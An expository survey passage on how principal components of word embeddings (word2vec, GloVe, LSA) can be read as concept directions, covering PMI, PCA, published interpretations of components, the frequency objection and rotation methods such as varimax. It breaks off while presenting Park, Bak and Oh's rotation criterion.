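# Interpretable concept directions in the leading subspaces of word embeddings

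## Word embeddings, principal components and directions that carry a concept

A word embedding gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, which is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred long. A program learns these vectors from a large body of text (a corpus), and words used in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The vector for *piano* is close to the one for *orchestra* and far from the one for *artillery*, even though the program is given no definitions. The approach rests on the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris put forward in 1954, that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

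Word embeddings represent words as points in a space. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these points spread out most, then the direction with the second most spread, and so on. These directions are the principal components, and the first few span the leading subspace. In many embeddings, the words at the far end of a leading component have an obvious topic in common, such as warfare or government. A concept direction is a direction along which words line up by a property that people can name, and its two ends are its poles. The existence of such directions is a little surprising because the training data contain no topic or category labels, only words near other words.

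### Co-occurrence and PMI

Word embeddings start from counts of how often words appear near each other. A window of a few words slides along the corpus, and the count for two words goes up by one whenever both fall inside it. These counts form a co-occurrence table with a row and a column for every word. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, used 1.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and a window of two words on each side. After they dropped words that appeared fewer than 100 times, 189,533 remained, giving a table of about 36 billion cells.

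Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are; *the* turns up next to everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i\,P_j}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate probabilities. The fraction compares how often the two words occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Its logarithm is positive when each word makes the other more likely (Allen, Balažević and Hospedales, 2019, *What the Vec?*), zero when the two are independent, and negative when each makes the other less likely.

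*Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) introduced the measure to the study of words. In 15 million words of Associated Press news, *doctors* occurs 1,105 times and *nurses* 241 times. If the words were unrelated, *nurses* would occupy any given position after *doctors* about 0.018 times in the whole corpus. Church and Hanks counted 30 cases within a five-word window. The ratio is roughly 1,700, and its base-2 logarithm, 10.7, is the pair's score. The pair *a* and *doctors* co-occurs more often, 41 times, but scores only 0.95. These scores don't account for the four positions that the window allows for the second word. Correcting for that subtracts 2 from every score, which means *a* precedes *doctors* less often than it would by chance. Church and Hanks also note that a narrow window favours set phrases such as *bread and butter*, while a wide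 one brings out looser relations of meaning.

Pairs that never co-occur are a nuisance, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A common repair replaces every negative value with zero. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, use a bounded relative of PMI instead, the normalised co-occurrence matrix M\*. In its simplest form it is

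$$M^*_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Two words that never co-occur score −2, two independent words score 0, and no pair scores above 2. For pairs close to independence, M\* approximately equals PMI.

### True pairs and random pairs

Word2vec, the best-known embedding program, processes the corpus one word pair at a time, without storing the co-occurrence table. It learns two vectors for each word, one for when the word is at the centre of a window and one for when it is context. Most users keep only the centre vectors.

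For each pair that really occurs in the text, the method of Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, draws $k$ random words as false partners. It then adjusts the vectors a little so as to raise

$$\log\sigma(w\cdot c)+\sum_{m=1}^{k}\log\sigma(-\,w\cdot c_m)$$

Here $w\cdot c$ is the inner product of the vectors of the word and its true partner (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), the $c_m$ are the vectors of the random partners, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. One can read $\sigma(w\cdot c)$ as the model's estimate of the probability that the pair came from real text. If *France* appears near *Paris*, the step moves their vectors closer together and moves *France* away from randomly drawn words such as *spoon*. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 random partners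 useful on small corpora and as few as 2 to 5 on large ones.

They also remove many occurrences of frequent words before training, because seeing *France* next to *the* is far less informative than seeing it next to *Paris*. At their usual setting, a word that makes up 5 per cent of the text loses almost 99 per cent of its occurrences.

Levy and Goldberg worked out where the pulls and pushes balance for a single pair of words. The number of pulls equals the pair's count in the corpus, and the number of pushes is, on average, $k$ times the count expected by chance. If each pair's inner product could vary independently of all the others, it would settle at the PMI of the two words minus $\log k$. With only a few hundred numbers per word, the vectors cannot match billions of these values at once, and training reaches a compromise that lies close to the leading eigenvectors of a co-occurrence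 matrix.

### Principal components, eigenvectors and singular values

Suppose there are $n$ word vectors $w_i$ with average $\mu$. The first principal component is the direction $u$ of length one along which the words vary most:

$$u_1=\arg\max_{\|u\|=1}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(u\cdot(w_i-\mu)\bigr)^2$$

Each principal component after the first is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as dimensions.

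Eigenvectors give a way to compute this. Multiplying a vector by a square matrix $A$ normally turns it to point somewhere else. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks (or flips), by a factor $\lambda$, its eigenvalue:

$$Av=\lambda v$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. One can also take the eigenvectors of a word-by-word association table directly. Each eigenvector then has one number per word, so it is a pattern across the vocabulary, and patterns with large eigenvalues account for much of the table.

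The singular value decomposition (SVD) does the same job for tables that need not be square:

$$X=USV^{\top}$$

In the singular value decomposition $X = USV^\top$, where each row of $X$ represents a word, the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, the diagonal matrix $S$ holds their sizes in decreasing order, and the rows of $U$ give each word's position along each direction. If the rows of $X$ are word vectors with their mean subtracted, the columns of $V$ are the principal components. Keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $S$ gives the best least-squares approximation to $X$ with $k$ directions.

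Centring word vectors, or subtracting their average, before an SVD can change the directions it finds. Word vectors share a common part, and *Linear Dimensionality Reduction for Word Embeddings in Tabular Data Classification* (2025) cites measurements that put its size at between a sixth and a half of a typical word vector's. In that paper's own data, where each job description is an average of many word vectors, the figure was eleven twelfths. Without centring, the first direction of an SVD tends to capture this common part, and because all words look alike along it, it does not give a nameable concept. Not all methods centre the data. *Principal Word Vectors* (2020) describes two otherwise similar methods, one from Lebret and Collobert that decomposes the co-occurrence matrix as it stands and one from Basirat and Nivre that subtracts the mean first.

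Even after centring, the leading components may not encode meaning. Mu and Viswanath's *All-but-the-Top* (2017) popularised deleting them. *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) takes up their argument that these components seem to encode word frequency, so removing them should make the vectors better at capturing similarity of meaning. Other researchers set out to name these same directions.

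### Six words and two topics

A toy vocabulary small enough to solve by hand illustrates the method. It has three military words (*army*, *enemy*, *naval*) and three musical ones (*piano*, *orchestra*, *vocal*). Let the association between two words be 1 if they share a topic and −0.4 if they do not. Each word's association with itself is also 1.

One pattern gives +1 to each military word and −1 to each musical word. Multiplying the row for *army* by this pattern yields 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.4 = 4.2, and the row for *piano* yields −4.2. The matrix multiplies the whole pattern by 4.2, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4.2. The pattern that gives +1 to all six words is also an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. The remaining four eigenvalues are 0 because words within a topic have identical rows.

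Each pattern, scaled to length one and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word vector. *Army* is then at (0.84, 0.55) and *piano* at (−0.84, 0.55), and the other words in each topic have the same coordinates. The inner product of *army* with itself is 0.70 + 0.30 = 1, and that of *army* with *piano* is −0.70 + 0.30 = −0.4. The inner products of these two-number vectors reproduce all 36 entries of the table.

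The average of the six vectors is (0, 0.55). Subtracting it from each vector makes every second coordinate zero. The remaining direction has *army*, *enemy* and *naval* at one end and *piano*, *orchestra* and *vocal* at the other, and most people would label it "military versus music".

In this example, centring did not change which direction came first. But if the association across topics is +0.4 instead of −0.4, so that all words are mildly related, the two eigenvalues swap, with 4.2 for "all words alike" and 1.8 for the topic contrast. The leading direction then has the same value for every word, unless the data are centred, which puts the topic contrast first again.

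### The basic recipe

On real data the procedure runs as follows.

1. Build a table of associations such as PMI or M\* and decompose it, or train vectors with a program such as word2vec.
2. Subtract the average vector. Some researchers also rescale the word vectors, as *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) does, so that long vectors do not dominate.
3. Compute the principal components and keep the first few.
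4. For each component, list the words that lie furthest towards each pole.
5. Look for what the words on a list have in common, and write down a name.

The first four steps are arithmetic, but in the fifth a person looks for a theme in a list of words, and people can easily find one in almost any ten words.

The results also depend on which words are included and how closeness to a pole is measured. The choice of words matters because principal components describe the spread of a particular set of points. Mikolov and colleagues applied PCA only to countries and their capital cities and plotted the result in two dimensions. The plot shows how the vectors organise countries and capitals, though the training included no information about what a capital is. Those two directions may not be the leading components of the full vocabulary. As for measuring closeness, ranking words by their inner product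 with a component favours long vectors, while ranking by angle ignores length. Karkada and colleagues ranked by angle, using word2vec vectors for 10,000 words trained on Wikipedia, and found *combat*, *enemy*, *offensive*, *deployed*, *naval* and *artillery* near the eleventh component. The seventh word on that list is *narrative*, which fits the military theme less well, and such imperfect lists are typical.

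### Signs and coordinates

The sign of a direction is arbitrary. If words vary most along $u$, they vary exactly as much along $-u$, and software may return either one. In the toy example, *army* could equally be at −0.84 and *piano* at +0.84. The "positive" pole is therefore no more important than the negative one, and anyone who compares components between two training runs must first flip signs to match. A convention can fix the sign. In *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) propose, among other conditions, making the first non-zero entry of each column positive.

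The raw coordinates of a trained embedding have no fixed meaning either. The word2vec objective depends on the vectors only through their inner products, and many different sets of vectors share the same inner products. Rotating the toy example by 45 degrees moves *army* to (0.20, 0.98) and *piano* to (−0.98, −0.20). Every coordinate changes and no column isolates the topic any more, but the inner products are still 1 and −0.4, so both versions fit the objective equally well. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a study of how far embeddings vary between runs, therefore treats the orientation of the space as random on every run and compares only quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as the angle between two words.

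Principal components avoid this problem because they rotate with the points. Running PCA on the rotated toy vectors recovers the military-music direction. This is the main reason to read components instead of columns. Other axes within the leading subspace may still be clearer than the components, so choosing which axes to read there is a separate decision.

When a program trains separate tables of word and context vectors, stretching one axis of the word vectors tenfold and shrinking the matching axis of the context vectors tenfold leaves all the products between words and contexts, and therefore the objective, unchanged. But it changes the angles between words, as Carrington and colleagues show for LSA (latent semantic analysis, an older method), word2vec and GloVe, another popular embedding program. The direction of greatest variance can change too. If a single table serves both roles,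 as in the work of Karkada and colleagues, only rotations and reflections leave the objective unchanged. Carrington and colleagues get the same result by constraining the word table, and they note that Mu and colleagues did so with a penalty on the size of both tables.

### Origin in latent semantic analysis

Replacing words with positions along a few leading directions comes from information retrieval, where searchers kept missing documents that used different words for the same thing. Furnas, Deerwester and colleagues (1988) presented the method at a conference in *Information Retrieval using a Singular Value Decomposition Model of Latent Semantic Structure*, and Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) gave the standard account in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*. They counted how often each term appears in each document, applied an SVD and kept about 100 directions. In a demonstration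 with nine titles and two directions, the query "human computer interaction" was close to all five titles on that subject, including two that share no indexed word with it. They described the directions as "artificial concepts" but did not try to interpret them or rotate them into a meaningful orientation, because they wanted better search results, which did not require interpretable directions.

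## What researchers read in the leading components

Several groups of researchers have interpreted the leading components by listing the words at the ends of each one, but they disagree about what the first one represents. It is a topic in vectors trained on Wikipedia, word frequency in a psychological analysis of news vectors, and part of speech in vectors from translation software. The news analysis also identified the second component as concreteness and the fifth as pleasantness. Much of the disagreement arises because the groups used different training texts, ran PCA on different sets of words, and chose names in different ways.

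### Topics

Karkada and colleagues give the clearest list of topics, using word vectors trained on Wikipedia. They trained on two billion words from articles of at least 500 words, with 200 numbers per vector and a context of 32 neighbouring words. They listed the words closest to some of the components and named the first three components themselves.

| Component | Some of the closest words | Name |
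|---|---|---|
| 1 | jones, scott, gary, frank, robinson | biography |
| 2 | government, council, national, state, republic | government |
| 3 | adjacent, located, bay, meters, road | geography |
| 12 | trained, skills, competitions, studying, teaching | none given |
| 13 | britain, anglo, welsh, scottish, sold | none given |
| 100 | il, northern, di, worker, oak | none given |

The label "Biography" is an inference, because the list contains only personal names. It is sensible, since Wikipedia has many articles about people, and Karkada and colleagues note that all three labels match common Wikipedia topics. But someone who didn't know the corpus might have chosen "English names" instead.

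Karkada and colleagues consider the eleventh to thirteenth components readable too. The eleventh gives the military list quoted earlier. The twelfth is roughly about education and the thirteenth about Britain, with some commerce mixed in (*ltd*, *produced*, *sold*). The hundredth has no obvious theme. Since the table jumps from 13 to 100, it doesn't show where the readable components stop. It also covers only one end of each direction, and no outside readers checked the names, as they would in a word intrusion test.

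Other work supports the general finding in less detail. Shin's *Interpreting Word Embeddings with Eigenvector Analysis* reports that words form semantically coherent groups along the individual dimensions of embeddings built by SVD. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) examines Russian embeddings, using the 10,000 or 100,000 most frequent words and the top 15 or 30 at each end of a component. It adds a rough automatic check that counts how many groups the selected words form, with fewer groups indicating a more coherent list. A program goes through the words from most to least frequent, adds each one to an existing group if the cosine (the usual measure of closeness in angle) is above about 0.6, and otherwise starts a new group.

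Some of the Russian components consist of prepositions and conjunctions. One component of a model trained with fastText, a program related to word2vec, contains Wikipedia authors and vocabulary from the site's discussion pages. That theme is easy to name, but it reflects how people write on Wikipedia and has little to do with how Russian organises meaning.

### Frequency, concreteness and affect

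Psychologists looked for dimensions of meaning long before word embeddings existed. In the 1950s Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum asked people to rate words on scales such as good–bad and big–small. A few underlying dimensions accounted for much of the variation in the ratings, chiefly how pleasant, how active and how powerful a thing seemed.

*The principal components of meaning, revisited* (Westbury, Yang and Anderson, 2024) describes how Hollis and Westbury correlated the first eight components of a word embedding with established measures, including word frequency, concreteness and valence (how pleasant a word is). They used 300-number vectors that Google had trained on news text with skip-gram, the version of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. The analysis covered 12,344 English words that had human ratings.

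A component received a label only if it passed two tests: no other component correlated as strongly with the measure, and no other measure correlated as strongly with the component. Four of the eight components passed with one of the original measures:

- PC1 with word frequency (correlation 0.42)
- PC2 with concreteness (0.64)
- PC5 with valence (0.50)
- PC7 with dominance, the sense of being in control (0.38)

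PC4 correlated about equally with word length and with the age at which people learn a word. The product of those two measures, called "specificity", fitted PC4 better than either alone. PC3, PC6 and PC8 were not labelled.

Judging by the squared correlations, PC2 shares 41 per cent of its variation with concreteness, but PC1 shares only 18 per cent with frequency. The words at the ends of PC1 don't suggest frequency either. One end has *implement*, *evaluate* and *strengthen*, and the other has *cherub*, *hussy* and *senorita*, which looks more like a contrast between purposeful action and people who are looked at, or between masculine and feminine. PC6 has *mango*, *herbs* and *honey* at one end and *throttle* and *microphone* at the other, so it may reflect edibility. Hollis and Westbury treated such readings as ideas for later research, because each is based on only a handful of the more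 than 12,000 words that a component orders.

Affect therefore appears among the early components of these vectors, but not first. *Principal Semantic Components of Language and the Measurement of Meaning* maps English words using synonyms and antonyms instead of running text, and in that map affect does come first. The first component runs from good to bad and the second from calming to exciting. *Serenity*, for example, is moderately good and very calm. Antonyms such as *good* and *bad* appear in similar contexts, so a word embedding tends to place them close together. The map is built to push antonyms apart, which makes the contrast between them large.

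In the 2024 revision, Westbury and colleagues used a larger embedding and changed the procedure. They first read the components, then turned what they saw into measures and tested how well these measures predicted words' positions along each component. Several measures that were not in the earlier analysis, including first-person and second-person verbs, names of people and places, and "personal relevance", strongly predicted early components. *Is it you you're looking for?* calculates personal relevance from how often a word occurs with *I*, without human ratings. For some components, the predictors also worked on embeddings trained on other corpora and with other methods.

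The names of people and places are the most interesting addition, because they match the first and third components in Wikipedia. The earlier analysis took its 12,344 words from lists compiled for psychological ratings. These lists contain few proper names, so a component made up of names was unlikely to appear.

### Grammar

Musil (2019), in *Examining Structure of Word Embeddings with PCA*, looked for parts of speech in the principal components of Czech word embeddings. The embeddings came from word2vec and several neural translation systems, all trained on the same collection of Czech and English fiction, with 25,000 word forms and 512 dimensions. Musil used a dictionary to mark whether each word was a noun, a verb, and so on, so the labels don't depend on anyone's impression of a word list. Musil then correlated these labels with the components.

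The first two components separate parts of speech only in the translation systems. Musil examined the simplest of these systems most closely. In the version that translates from Czech, the first component has verbs at one end and nouns at the other. In the version that translates into Czech, the first component separates adjectives from nouns, and the second separates verbs from both. In word2vec, nouns and verbs separate only along the third to fifth components, where the verbs form several clusters, one made up almost entirely of infinitives and another of modal verbs such as *musí* ("must").

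Yet all three sets of vectors contain similar amounts of grammatical information. Musil trained a small classifier to predict a word's part of speech from its vector alone. It was right 95.0 per cent of the time with word2vec, 94.7 per cent with the system translating from Czech and 97.8 per cent with the one translating into Czech. However, this information accounts for more of the variance in the translation systems' vectors. In *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, Orzechowska and Baayen (2026) likewise predict case, number, gender and tense from Polish word vectors far more accurately than by guessing the most common category. Such a result does not show whether the leading components encode grammar.

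Musil also examined a network trained to classify comments on a Czech film site as positive or negative. Its first component runs from words such as "stupidity" and "worse" to "magnificent" and "brilliant". The positive end also includes the titles of well-liked films and the number 95, which appears there because users often rate films in per cent. The second component runs from lukewarm words such as "mediocre" to intensifiers such as "absolutely". No component has a correlation above 0.07 with any part of speech.

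### One set of vectors, many books

PCA on a single embedding can also give different components for different sets of words. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026), in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, applied PCA to each of 28 literary and scientific texts. They replaced each word of a book with its 300-dimensional GloVe vector, trained on Wikipedia and newswire, and ran PCA on the resulting sequence, so a word that occurs 200 times counts 200 times. They left out each book's 100 most frequent words and any word that occurs fewer than five times, which reduced *War and Peace* from about 565,000 words to 235,000.

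Degli Esposti and Montemurro closely read the components of four books, three of them novels, and named each component from the top six words at each end. They found the second component partly specific to the book. One end has *regiment*, *infantry* and *cavalry* in *War and Peace*, *northern*, *islands* and *sea* in *On the Origin of Species*, and *william*, *edward* and *sir* in *Ulysses*. The other end has the same conversational vocabulary in all three novels, such as *really* and *yourself*, but words of reasoning in *On the Origin of Species*, such as *infer* and *judgment*.

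For *Great Expectations*, they call the first of these ends riverine and mention the river, the marshes and the forge. Its six words are *river*, *near*, *opened*, *fell*, *port* and *centre*. Marshes and a forge are settings of the novel but aren't on the list, so knowledge of the book seems to have helped with the naming.

They attribute the first component to the geometry of GloVe and say that all four books share both ends of it. The word lists support this well for the novels, where rare names and dialect words are at one end and general words such as *government* are at the other. They support it less well for Darwin's book, where biological terms such as *sessile* and *faunas* are opposite *he*, *him* and *said*.

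In the same work, Degli Esposti and Montemurro checked the components without relying on word lists. For each one, they marked the 5 per cent of positions in the book whose words lie furthest towards one end of the component and measured the gaps between them. They then divided the standard deviation of the gaps by the average gap. This ratio would be about 0.975 if the marked words fell at random, and higher values mean that the words cluster. For the third component of *War and Peace*, which has *walked*, *sat* and *feet* at the marked end, the ratio is 2.02, and the marked words cluster in the battle and campaign chapters. Shuffling the book lowers the ratio to 0.97.

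In all 28 texts, each of the first 20 components scored higher for the real text than for either the shuffled text or a second reordering that preserves long-range patterns in how common successive words are. So each of these components follows something that varies over the course of a book. But a high score doesn't show that a label is right, because the first component of *War and Peace* scores 1.64 and Degli Esposti and Montemurro regard it as an artefact.

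### Why the readings differ

The training task is the best-supported explanation for what the leading components encode. Musil's word2vec and translation vectors come from the same Czech text, yet part of speech appears in the third to fifth components of the word2vec vectors and in the first component of the translation vectors. The translation model is trained to produce grammatical Czech sentences, which depends heavily on the difference between nouns and adjectives. Word2vec is trained only to predict nearby words, and the topic of the passage helps a great deal with that.

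The choice of words also affects the components. The GloVe vectors were the same for every book and PCA ignores word order, so the second component can differ between *War and Peace* and *Ulysses* only because the two books contain different words in different proportions.

The leading components also depend on how a method weights associations. When Karkada and colleagues decomposed a PMI table of the same Wikipedia text, with negative values set to zero, personal names filled the first two components and government dropped to third. The component that best matched word2vec's twelfth, which is about education, was about music, with *piano*, *vocal* and *orchestra*. They argue that word2vec never reaches the PMI table, so the best approximation to that table is a poor guide to what word2vec learns. A later section covers the theory.

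The corpus clearly affects the labels. A component of personal names makes sense for an encyclopaedia with many biographies, and the number 95 would probably not mean praise outside a film-rating site. But some of the predictors that Westbury and colleagues found carry over to other corpora, so the leading components reflect more than the subject matter of a particular corpus.

There is less evidence on the size of the context window. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give a common rule of thumb that windows of one to three words on each side produce more grammatical vectors, and windows of four to ten produce more semantic ones. That fits the topics Karkada and colleagues found with a wide context, and the absence of grammar from the first two components of Musil's word2vec model, which used a window of 11. Karkada and colleagues say their main results were not sensitive to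 context length, though they don't print word lists for other lengths. Language could also be part of the explanation, because Czech verbs and nouns have many forms, each with its own vector, which gives a Czech vocabulary more grammatical variety than an English one.

Centring probably explains little, since Hollis and Westbury, Mu and Viswanath, and Degli Esposti and Montemurro all subtracted the average vector first and all found frequency or something close to it in the first component. Hollis and Westbury also rescaled each of the 300 coordinates to have the same variance. This step is questionable in principle, because the coordinate axes of a trained embedding are arbitrary and rescaling along different axes would give different components. If the variances were already similar, rescaling would make little difference.

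Some of the disagreement is only about names. Researchers who correlate components with a fixed set of measures can't label one "government" unless the set includes a measure of government. Those who read word lists can easily miss frequency, because people are poor at noticing that one list of words is somewhat rarer than another. The first component of the Google vectors shows both problems, since it correlates with frequency but reads like a contrast between action and femininity.

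### The frequency objection

If the top components mostly reflect how common words are, the themes that people see in them might be accidental. This is the main objection to reading them, and it comes from *All-but-the-Top*. Mu and Viswanath plotted words by their positions along the first two components and compared these with word frequency, and the relationship is visible to the eye. Their remedy is to delete the first $D$ components of the centred vectors:

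$$v'(w)=\tilde v(w)-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\bigl(u_i\cdot\tilde v(w)\bigr)\,u_i$$

Here $\tilde v(w)$ is the centred vector of word $w$, and $u_i$ is the $i$-th component. As a rule of thumb, $D$, the number of components deleted, is about a hundredth of the number of dimensions. For 300-dimensional vectors, they deleted three components from word2vec and two from GloVe.

*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* explains that the leading components contribute most to the cosine similarity between two words, so if those components reflect frequency, two words can look similar merely because both are rare.

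The deletions improved the vectors on most tests. Agreement with human judgments of word similarity rose by an average of 1.7 points over seven datasets. The largest gain was for GloVe on a set of rare words, from 46.4 to 52.0, as one would expect if the deleted components encoded frequency. However, GloVe's score on the oldest dataset fell from 77.0 to 74.4.

In another test, a program sorts concepts into categories, for example putting *bear* and *cat* together as animals. After the components were deleted, word2vec's score rose by between 9 and 10 points on two of the three datasets, while GloVe's stayed the same on those two. If the deleted components had carried the main topics, the sorting should have become harder.

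One answer to the objection is that Mu and Viswanath computed components over the entire vocabulary, which in the Google News vectors has three million entries, most of them very rare. Hollis and Westbury used the same vectors but kept only 12,344 rated words. The first component still correlated with frequency, but the second correlated most strongly with concreteness. Karkada and colleagues kept only the 10,000 most frequent words, and their training reduced the influence of the most common words, as word2vec normally does.

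Degli Esposti and Montemurro compared results with and without the 100 most frequent words of a book. With these words included, the first component mainly separated *the*, *of* and *and* from rarer words. Removing all 100 weakened this contrast and made topics easier to see. The first component still did not represent a topic, but the second and third had readable themes.

Frequency and meaning are also hard to separate. People talk about some subjects more than others, so a direction that separates words by subject will usually also separate common words from rare ones to some extent. In the Google vectors, 99 of the 300 components correlate reliably with frequency, compared with 23 for concreteness, so deleting the top two or three removes only some of the frequency information, along with whatever else those components contain.

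The improved test scores don't prove that the deleted components lack meaning either. Mu and Viswanath also delete them to spread the vectors more evenly in all directions, which could help even if the components were good topics. Suppose one component separates government words from all others. *Minister* and *tax* then look alike because both belong to government, and deleting the component makes their different meanings easier to see. A test that sorts words into animals, tools and vehicles may depend on finer distinctions, which later components carry.

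On balance, the frequency objection is strong for the first component or two of pretrained embeddings with huge vocabularies, but much weaker from the second component onwards once researchers restrict the vocabulary or drop the most common words. It is also weaker for the Wikipedia lists, though word lists alone can't rule out that names like *jones* and *scott* also differ from other words in frequency. Correlating frequency with positions along those components would settle the question.

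### How much variance a component holds

In the toy example with two topics, a single component held all the variance after centring, but in real embeddings the variance is spread over many components. In *War and Peace*, the first component accounts for 7.0 per cent of the variance, the second for 4.2 per cent, and the first ten together for 27 per cent. In the other three books that Degli Esposti and Montemurro read closely, the first ten account for 25 to 27 per cent. If the variance were spread evenly over 300 dimensions, each component would hold 0.33 per cent, so the first component of *War and Peace* holds about 21 times an even share.

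The variance of the Google vectors is also spread across many components. Hollis and Westbury needed 254 of the 300 components to account for 95 per cent of it, compared with 280 after they shuffled the numbers within each word's vector to destroy any pattern. A name such as "government" or "concreteness" therefore describes a tendency across the whole vocabulary. For most words, the position along any one component gives only a small part of the meaning.

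Mu and Viswanath found that the variance drops steeply over roughly the first ten components and then levels off. This matters for interpretation because PCA can identify a component only if its variance differs from that of its neighbours. If two components had exactly the same variance, PCA could return any pair of perpendicular axes in their plane. When the variances are close, a small change in the data can rotate the axes. Degli Esposti and Montemurro warn that such rotations can change the clustering score of an individual component. In the flat part of the curve, where the hundredth component lies, an unreadable word list may mean only that PCA has mixed several readable directions together.

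## Rotating the leading subspace to get clearer concepts

Data can determine a subspace precisely without determining the axes inside it. In the six-word example, if the association between military and musical words is 0, the pattern with 1 for each military word and 0 for each musical word is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, and so is the reverse pattern. Because the eigenvalues are equal, every combination of the two patterns is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. This includes their sum, which treats all six words alike, and their difference, which gives military and musical words opposite signs.

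| Axes | *army*, *enemy*, *naval* | *piano*, *orchestra*, *vocal* |
|---|---|---|
| military, music | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| sum, difference | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |

Both sets of coordinates give inner products of 1 within a topic and 0 across topics, so both fit the table exactly. Most people would find the military and music axes easier to name, but the fit gives no reason to prefer them.

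Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties cause the same trouble, because a change of 1 per cent in the table can turn the axes by 45 degrees. If the association across topics is 0.01 instead of 0, the eigenvalues become 3.03 and 2.97, and the eigenvectors are the sum and the difference of the two topics. If the association across topics stays at 0 but the military words are 1 per cent more strongly associated with one another, the eigenvalues are 3.03 and 3, and the eigenvectors are the two pure topics.

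Centring removes the tie between two topics because it leaves only the difference between them, but it does not remove a tie among three. If the vocabulary also had three gardening words, unrelated to the rest, the centred topics would lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle, which has the same variance in every direction of its plane.

*Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* compares two fastText models trained separately on Russian Wikipedia with the same settings, using the 50 words at each end of every component. The early components of the two models share many of these words and come in nearly the same order, but later components have very similar singular values and cannot be matched with confidence. The thirteenth Wikipedia component, which mixes British words with commercial ones, looks like a blend produced by nearly equal singular values, though a word list alone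 can't confirm that.

The same work defines a score for how readable a component is. With word vectors of length one as the rows of $W$, the score of component $k$ is

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ik}\,W_{jk}\,(W_i\cdot W_j)$$

A component's readability score is high when similar words have similar positions along it. The first singular direction has the highest score of any single direction, but the total over all components is the same for every rotation, so by this measure rotating can only move readability from one component to another. Any reason to prefer another set of axes has to come from a different property of the data. The methods below all use the shape of the distribution of words along each axis.

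### Varimax

Psychologists met this problem in factor analysis, which reduces the answers to many test questions to a few underlying factors. In the 1930s and 1940s Louis Thurstone proposed turning the axes until each question depended on as few factors as possible, which he called simple structure. He did this by hand. Henry Kaiser's varimax (1958) replaced the judgment with a formula, which Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, write as

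$$v(R)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left([UR]_{i\ell}^4-\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_{q=1}^{n}[UR]_{q\ell}^2\Bigr)^2\right)$$

$U$ holds the positions of $n$ items along $k$ components, and varimax is the rotation $R$ that maximizes $v$. When the columns of $U$ have length one and are at right angles, as in PCA, the subtracted term is the same for every rotation, so only the sum of fourth powers matters. *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020) points out that varimax then coincides with an older criterion called quartimax.

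Fourth powers favour a few large values over many moderate ones. In the six-word example, each word adds 1 to the total on the topic axes and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 on the sum and difference axes. The totals are 6 and 3, so varimax rotates to the topic axes.

Many statisticians doubted that such axes could mean anything. In 1956 Anderson and Rubin showed that if the underlying factors follow a Gaussian (bell curve) distribution, all rotations fit equally well. Cosma Shalizi later asked, if rotating the factors has no consequences, "how on Earth can we interpret them?"

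Rohe and Zeng use James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that, among distributions with independent coordinates, only the Gaussian looks the same after every rotation. Any other such distribution therefore contains information about where its axes lie. They prove that varimax recovers the true factors, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent of one another and each is leptokurtic, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a Gaussian. A leptokurtic factor has a kurtosis above 3, the Gaussian's value. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance.

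Word topics plausibly satisfy the condition on shape. Rohe and Zeng show that any factor that is zero for more than five-sixths of the items, but not for all of them, is leptokurtic. A topic that applies equally to 2 per cent of the vocabulary and not at all to the rest has a kurtosis of about 48. If two such topics are independent, an axis halfway between them has a kurtosis of only about 25.5, so kurtosis distinguishes the pure topics from the mixture. Independence is harder to defend, because topics overlap.

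Their main example is a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and 102,660 words. They computed 50 components, discarded twelve that were dominated by a few outlying articles, and kept the leading eight of the rest because the singular values drop after the eighth. When they plotted the components in pairs, the articles formed streaks radiating from the centre. These streaks lay at an angle to the principal component axes, and varimax rotated the axes to line up with them. Thurstone used such plots as a check, writing that points spread evenly inside a circle leave "one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn".

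Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, brought these rotations to word embeddings. They trained word2vec and GloVe on English Wikipedia and rotated all 300 dimensions, not just a leading subspace. Their rotations minimise a general cost with an adjustable weight $\kappa$:

$$f(\Lambda)=(1-\kappa)\sum_i\sum_j\sum_{l\neq j}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2+\kappa\sum_j\sum_i\sum_{l\neq i}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2$$

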